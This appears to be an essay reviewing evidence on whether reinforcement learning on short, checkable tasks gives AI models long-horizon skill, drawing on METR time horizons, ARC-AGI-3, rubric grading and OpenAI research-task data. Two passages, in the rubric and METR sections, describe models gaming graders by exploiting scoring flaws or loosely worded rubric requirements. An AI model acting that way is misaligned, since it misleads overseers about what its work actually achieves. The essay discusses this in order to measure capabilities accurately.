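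So the obstacle shrank roughly as Patel predicted, and scores rose over the same period. This fits his explanation but doesn't establish it, because the leading laboratories haven't said how much their models practised on copied applications, and the same models improved at many other things. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same applications and let only one restart from identical states.

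Copying software is also much easier than copying a market. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) points out that environments written in code only work for domains that someone can specify in a program. It instead trains a model to predict how an environment will respond. A learned simulator of voters might be useful, but it could learn only from past elections. An agent trained against it could learn to win over simulated voters in ways that would fail with real ones.

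### Amodei's remark about context length

Patel also draws on *Dario Amodei*, an interview from early 2026 in which he asked Amodei why models get worse when their context is very long. Amodei answered that if a company trains a model at a small context length and then serves it at a long one, "maybe you get these degradations." Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short-horizon tasks doesn't necessarily generalize to long-horizon ones, though he adds that he may be reading too much into it.

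Amodei's answer about long context doesn't mention RL, and he is probably talking about the amount of text a model can handle, which is different from the delay between a decision and its result. A model could answer a question about a million-token archive immediately, while a business decision that needs only a page of notes could take a year to pay off. Amodei calls long context an engineering problem, and his remedy is to train at longer lengths and solve the memory problems of serving them. His answer does support the narrower claim that models may need practice with long inputs to use them well, but the small model that failed on sixteen-step chains of table operations is better evidence for that claim.

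### Learning within the context window

In the same interview, Amodei argues for expecting broad transfer by comparing RL with the early history of pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 generalized much better after training on a broad sample of the web. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough form of linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem. He thinks RL is following the same path as laboratories move from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, the RL environments don't have to cover every skill a model will need, because their purpose is to help it generalize.

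The model can then learn the details of a particular job from its context window. "There's real learning that happens in context," Amodei says, and he estimates that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read it at the start of the job. Amodei thinks that broad training and learning in context may together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he isn't certain.

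If he is right, a model may not need the long-run outcome in its training. A person can open a vending business without having practised on thousands of earlier ones and received a score for each. She has general knowledge, keeps records, and replaces a supplier when she notices it is always late. A model that could do the same would need training only in how to learn from evidence, and short tasks provide some of that. Fixing an unfamiliar program, for example, requires forming a guess, testing it and giving it up if it fails. The lack of replay would matter much less, since people learn without it too, as politicians do when they can't replay their elections. It also wouldn't matter much that training takes far more examples than a person needs, because a company pays for training once and then uses the model in billions of sessions, as Patel says in his own account of the optimists' case.

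Context length is a practical difficulty in this case. If running the business produced 30,000 tokens of messages and reasoning a day, a year would take about 11 million tokens, and a context window of a million tokens would be full in 33 days. The model would then depend on summaries of its earlier work. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* suggests that windows holding months of work could ease this, especially if a model used its idle time to connect the things it had recorded.

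Having information in the context window also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. Bansal et al. (2026), in *Let's (not) Just Put Things in Context*, made small changes to a model's weights based on the text it had just received. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised scores on two collections of long-context tests by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points, and it used computation more effectively than longer reasoning did. The result suggests that models may learn better during a task if their weights change too. It doesn't show that they need training on long-run outcomes, because these updates came from the text the model had been given.

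Patel objects that programming is an unusually favourable case, because the code records most of what a worker needs to know. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and much of what they learn isn't written down. Amodei replies that a model with full use of a computer could study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and could ask questions. In his essay, Patel adds that a model loses anything it learns in context when the session ends, unless that gets into its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicting that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

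The harder question is whether a model that has learned from clear evidence can also learn from ambiguous evidence. A failed software test usually points to a fault, but a company's bad quarter may only be bad luck. People cope with such evidence but make many mistakes, and it isn't known how much of a good manager's judgment comes from experience gained slowly. Amodei is less confident about tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He says models already generalize substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but gives no figures.

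### Rewarding chat instead of mathematics

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured this kind of transfer in short conversations. They used RL to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts, and varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which checked the final answer against the correct one, or from a reward model, which was trained to predict human preferences and was never given a correct answer.

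MATH500 and HumanEval test mathematics and programming. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use another language model to compare replies to open-ended requests, and the score is the share of comparisons the trained model wins.

| Prompts and reward (scores in %) | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
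| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

RL on chat nearly matched RL on mathematics on tests of mathematics and code, but it scored lower on the hardest competition problems, with 11.7% on the AIME compared with 14.3%. On chat benchmarks, RL on mathematics with a verifier produced 71% of the chat-trained model's gain on Arena-Hard and 45% of its gain on AlpacaEval 2. Training on more checkable problems didn't seem to close this gap, since another team's model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored about the same as the mathematics model on both benchmarks.

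Some of the transfer probably came from learning to answer in a usable form. An 8-billion-parameter base model initially scored 32.9% on HumanEval, below the smaller model, and rose to 87.2% after RL on mathematics. The larger model is unlikely to have known so much less about programming than the smaller one. In mathematics, however, Yin and colleagues checked the errors on MATH500 and found that nearly all of the improvement came from better reasoning.

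The chat-trained model may also have had an advantage on the chat tests, because its reward model and the judge could both give high scores to replies that people wouldn't prefer. Replacing the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash cut the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics model on Arena-Hard from 15.2 points to 7.7. The chat-trained model wrote longer replies, but it still led when the scoring discounted length and formatting.

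Both sides can cite these results. Training on checkable problems improved open-ended replies a great deal, but the gains levelled off well below those from training with a direct reward. Yin and colleagues tested only single answers of limited length and left long agent tasks to future work. A judge can assess a chat reply as soon as the model has written it, but it can't immediately assess a decision whose quality depends on what customers do next year.

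### Grading professional work with a rubric

For longer work, a laboratory can replace the single preference score with a rubric, as in KLong's training. A second model marks each requirement as met or unmet, and the important ones count for more. KLong's tasks involved research code, so running the code provided some evidence, but legal and financial documents can't be tested this way.

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes RL with rubrics on synthetic tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. The company reports that its model improved on all six benchmarks of professional work used, by an average of 4.1 points, and wrote 6.5% fewer tokens than the open model it started from.

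Writing the requirements is the hard part. In the company's example, a note to a board has to separate what the board can approve now, a particular financial forecast, from what still needs a lawyer's clearance. A requirement that the note use the phrase "sole forecast basis" and put the approval request first would reject good notes that express the same thing differently. A requirement that it give a "useful forecast update" would accept notes that leave out the lawyer. The version that works names the forecast and requires the note to say both that the board can approve it now and what still needs clearance. Such errors matter more in RL, because a model that produces many attempts will find the bad answers that the wording accepts. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports a similar weakness in checks done by ordinary programs. A check on a walking route that looked only at the places along it would also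 accept a driving route.

Paper Instruments also considered training on records of real users' work and decided against it, partly for Patel's reason. Group-relative training would need an exact reconstruction of each user's environment, which had since changed. The company thinks careful snapshots could solve that problem, but it found unstated preferences harder to handle. Someone who asks about the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a reward based on the user's reaction would penalize a model that reasonably ranked them by market value.

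The gain is modest, and the evidence for it comes from a company selling the model. A model judge can also be wrong about the substance of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) cites a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4, judging its own results, couldn't reliably tell correct ones from flawed ones. *OSWORLD 2.0* lets model judges decide only 11.5% of the total score, and reports testing each judge on correct results and on wrong ones that looked similar.

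Even an excellent judge assesses the document, not what happens when someone acts on it. A rubric for a vending business plan could require each supplier's delivery time and enough cash to cover two bad months. These sensible requirements reflect strategy that the rubric's author already knew. Training on them could bring a model up to the standard of good professional practice, but discovering a better strategy this way would be much harder, because that strategy might score lower on the rubric.

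### Olympiad proofs

In 2025, OpenAI reported a result that seemed to overcome one difficulty in checking. An unreleased model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The model solved five of the six problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools. Because the olympiad requires full proofs, a program couldn't grade the work just by comparing final answers. Three former medallists graded it independently.

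A month or so earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that models would manage such problems. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said of the proofs that RL would need. His objection concerned training. Three people can grade six proofs in a test, but a training run the size of R1-Zero's would need 5.3 million grades.

OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose reasoner without specific training for the olympiad, and credited advances in RL. One of its researchers said the same RL system had helped train an agent product and a model that wrote code for nearly ten hours in a programming contest. But the company didn't disclose how it had rewarded the model. Skill at finding checkable answers may have transferred to writing proofs, which would support the general-skills view. OpenAI may instead have found a way to grade proofs automatically, in which case the model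 had direct practice at writing them and the result is weaker evidence of transfer.

On either explanation, RL can improve work that takes people a lot of effort to check. But a proof is still easier to train on than an election campaign, because a judge needs only the written text, a valid proof stays valid, and the model can attempt the same problem a thousand times without changing it.

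## What the record of frontier models on long tasks shows

AI labs rarely publish controlled experiments on their largest models, but outsiders have measured what each new model can do. If training on short problems stopped helping at some task length, these measurements might show it. They can't easily show what caused an improvement, because developers changed many things at once between models.

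### METR's time horizons since early 2025

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Model | Added to METR's series | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
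| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' values by up to about a fifth, so the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat high.

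The uncertainty in each estimate is larger than the correction. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks and more than an hour longer on the new set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, so the value for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

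In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 40 times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a year and a half before Astra. However, the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and METR estimated the lengths of the new tasks.

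Equal multiples of length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length as METR's curve assumes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so most of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place in the range where length adds little difficulty. The first reasoning models appeared during that period, and crediting their training with the whole rise would overstate its effect. This problem applies less to the growth since early 2025, which took place above that range.

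Cheating could also inflate the horizons if successful cheats were counted as ordinary successes. A model may pass an automatic test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and RL with checkable rewards can encourage this. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review and rescore where necessary. Any inflation would be largest for the newest models, because their estimates depend on a small number of very long tasks.

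### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. Its long tasks require persistence, careful execution and some ability to change approach, but the aim is clear from the start and a program can check the result.

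Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways, acknowledged by METR, in which METR's tasks differ from real work. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require economical use of a limited resource, and rarely punish a single mistake. A vending business differs on all four counts. Its owner may care about more than a score, its suppliers bargain, its cash is limited, and one large order of the wrong drinks can ruin a month's business.

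Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether models will replace large numbers of workers. That may be fair as a criticism of forecasts, but the series does show, more narrowly, that accumulating errors did not keep models from finishing checkable work of more than a few hours, which was still a possibility in early 2025.

METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as computer use and self-driving, using less robust data. The trends were similar, but the horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

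### Several kinds of training at once

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra, developers improved pre-training, expanded RL on mathematics and code, trained models on long agent tasks, and built better harnesses. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons to improvements in reliability, adapting to mistakes, reasoning, and tool use. Any of the four changes could have contributed to each of these improvements.

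The trend therefore doesn't show whether the general-skills view or the long-run-training view is right. Performance on long tasks kept rising, as we would expect if the general-skills view were right, but laboratories were also training on multi-hour tasks during this period. The record is evidence against a more pessimistic view, that all of these methods together would soon stop working on longer tasks.

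A sudden jump after a large increase in RL would have been more informative. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought such an increase might bring METR's 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. He found no very large jump, though the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after August 2025. One would expect steady growth if several inputs were improving together, but RL alone could also produce it if laboratories expanded it gradually.

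Even access to a laboratory's internal data hasn't settled what causes progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, and was confident that faster growth in computation wasn't responsible. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Neither account separates one kind of training from another, and outsiders can't easily judge between them because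 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index it used covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 provide the closest thing to a clean comparison, though it is an old one. They share a base model, but only R1 had large-scale RL on mathematics, code and logic. R1 carried out far more steps than V3 in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test. This is strong evidence that reasoning training improves the execution of a given plan, but the test didn't require the models to make a plan or use tools.

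A comparison of V3 and R1 would be harder to interpret on agent tasks. V3 was a finished chat model with further training of its own, and R1's worked examples had given it almost no practice at acting over several rounds. A weak result for R1 could therefore come from these differences in training rather than a failure of its reasoning to transfer. The harness can also affect the result, because one designed for chat models might hide some of the gains from reasoning training. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its usual harness for o1 and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

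### Simulated businesses and unfamiliar games

Simulated businesses come closer to testing strategy because early choices limit later ones. The final balance in Vending-Bench depends on persistence, execution and judgment, so a low balance doesn't show which was missing. The model may have chosen bad products or forgotten to reorder good ones.

In Chen and colleagues' software-company simulation, a program of hand-written rules beat every model. The program followed its rules every time but couldn't rethink its plan, so its success suggests that the models could have earned much more by following a decent plan consistently. It doesn't show that judgment was unimportant, because people used their own judgment to choose the rules.

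A high score would also be ambiguous, because a developer could have trained the model on many similar simulations. Success after such training would show that RL can teach a model to run this kind of business, but it would be little evidence about whether training on mathematics and code had done so. Outsiders could distinguish the two cases only if the developer disclosed its training tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 tries to make practice less useful by presenting models with unfamiliar interactive games. People can solve all of its environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra had two results in September:

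| Harness for GPT-6 Astra | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for all developers | 62.7 |
| Provider Adapter, with context-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9 |

The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 37-point difference came from the harness alone, with the same model on the same day, so crediting all of a score like 99.9% to training would be badly wrong. The adapter changed how the system managed its context, which also suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of a long series of moves and observations.

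A model facing an unfamiliar game has to explore, form a guess about how the game works and drop it when the evidence contradicts it. This tests judgment better than following a specification does. The foundation scores models on games it doesn't fully release, so developers can't simply train on the answers, but they can create other games of the same type. Games also respond immediately to each move, while the owner of a vending business can't immediately test a theory about winter demand.

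### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work avoid some of the problems with benchmarks, because the tasks are ones that people actually needed done. The November 2026 instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
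| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

Success on the longer tasks improved at least as much as on the shorter ones. Success rates also fell more slowly with task length than Ord's half-life model would predict. That model assumes a constant risk of failure, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%.

Differences between kinds of work probably explain part of this. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An agent can watch a training run for hours while making few decisions, so a long monitoring task may be easier than a short programming task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58%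 for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Researchers may also give an agent a long task only when they expect it to succeed, which would make long tasks look easier than they are. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement might come from changes in what its researchers delegated. But if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work of the same length, the record could understate the improvement.

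The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. The success rates left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so even these real-world data favour work that somebody could check. The data measure how well agents carry out work under human direction much better than they measure how well agents choose what to do.

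### Naam's 16 minutes

Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He estimates that agents succeed four times out of five on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. For comparison, he converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style time horizons. The results are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times his estimates.

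Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. At that ratio, a task that takes a researcher 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors more than two and a half hours.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a three-hour task, with the same risk of failure in each minute. Its 80% horizon is then 58 minutes. If it also fails 15% of requests whatever their length, perhaps because they are unclear or in a field where it is weak, its 80% horizon drops to 16 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from 3 hours to 2 hours 18 minutes.

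Together, these two effects could account for the whole 33-fold gap, but only if both were at full strength. Naam has also already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He reports that the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

His point about growth is harder to answer, because a constant difference in how people time tasks can't explain why the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. A shift towards harder requests might explain it, but OpenAI's data don't show how large the shift was. The slow growth is compatible with the large gains on tasks of several hours, because an agent can get much better at difficult work while still failing too many easy requests for its 80% horizon to rise much. Those failures would matter a great deal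 to an owner who wants to leave a vending business alone for a year.

### Research that somebody has to judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

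Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. They completed the engineering, and may well have practised similar work in training. The results suggest that agents can build and run experiments without producing research that an expert will accept. But there were only two questions, and developers have since released stronger models.

METR's November update tested judgment more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). How bad this is depends on how many human proposals would have met the same standard. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

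Scoring an argument doesn't take days, so the models' weakness at it can't come mainly from accumulated errors or a full context window. This weakness suggests that some judgment fails to transfer even when the task is short. More training on long tasks wouldn't necessarily fix it, since neither short nor long training may have given models a good enough signal of what counts as a sound argument.

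Results on ordinary office work were similarly discouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own capabilities index. A single verdict on the finished work doesn't show whether a model failed because of poor judgment or careless execution.

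OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited every central idea to people, and agents helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One credited it with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited all the ideas they named to people.

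These are recollections from the company's employees, and they concern suggestions made within a conversation, not a research programme that an agent chose and pursued for months. Some of the researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close checking. One had no confidence that people would stay better at generating ideas for long.
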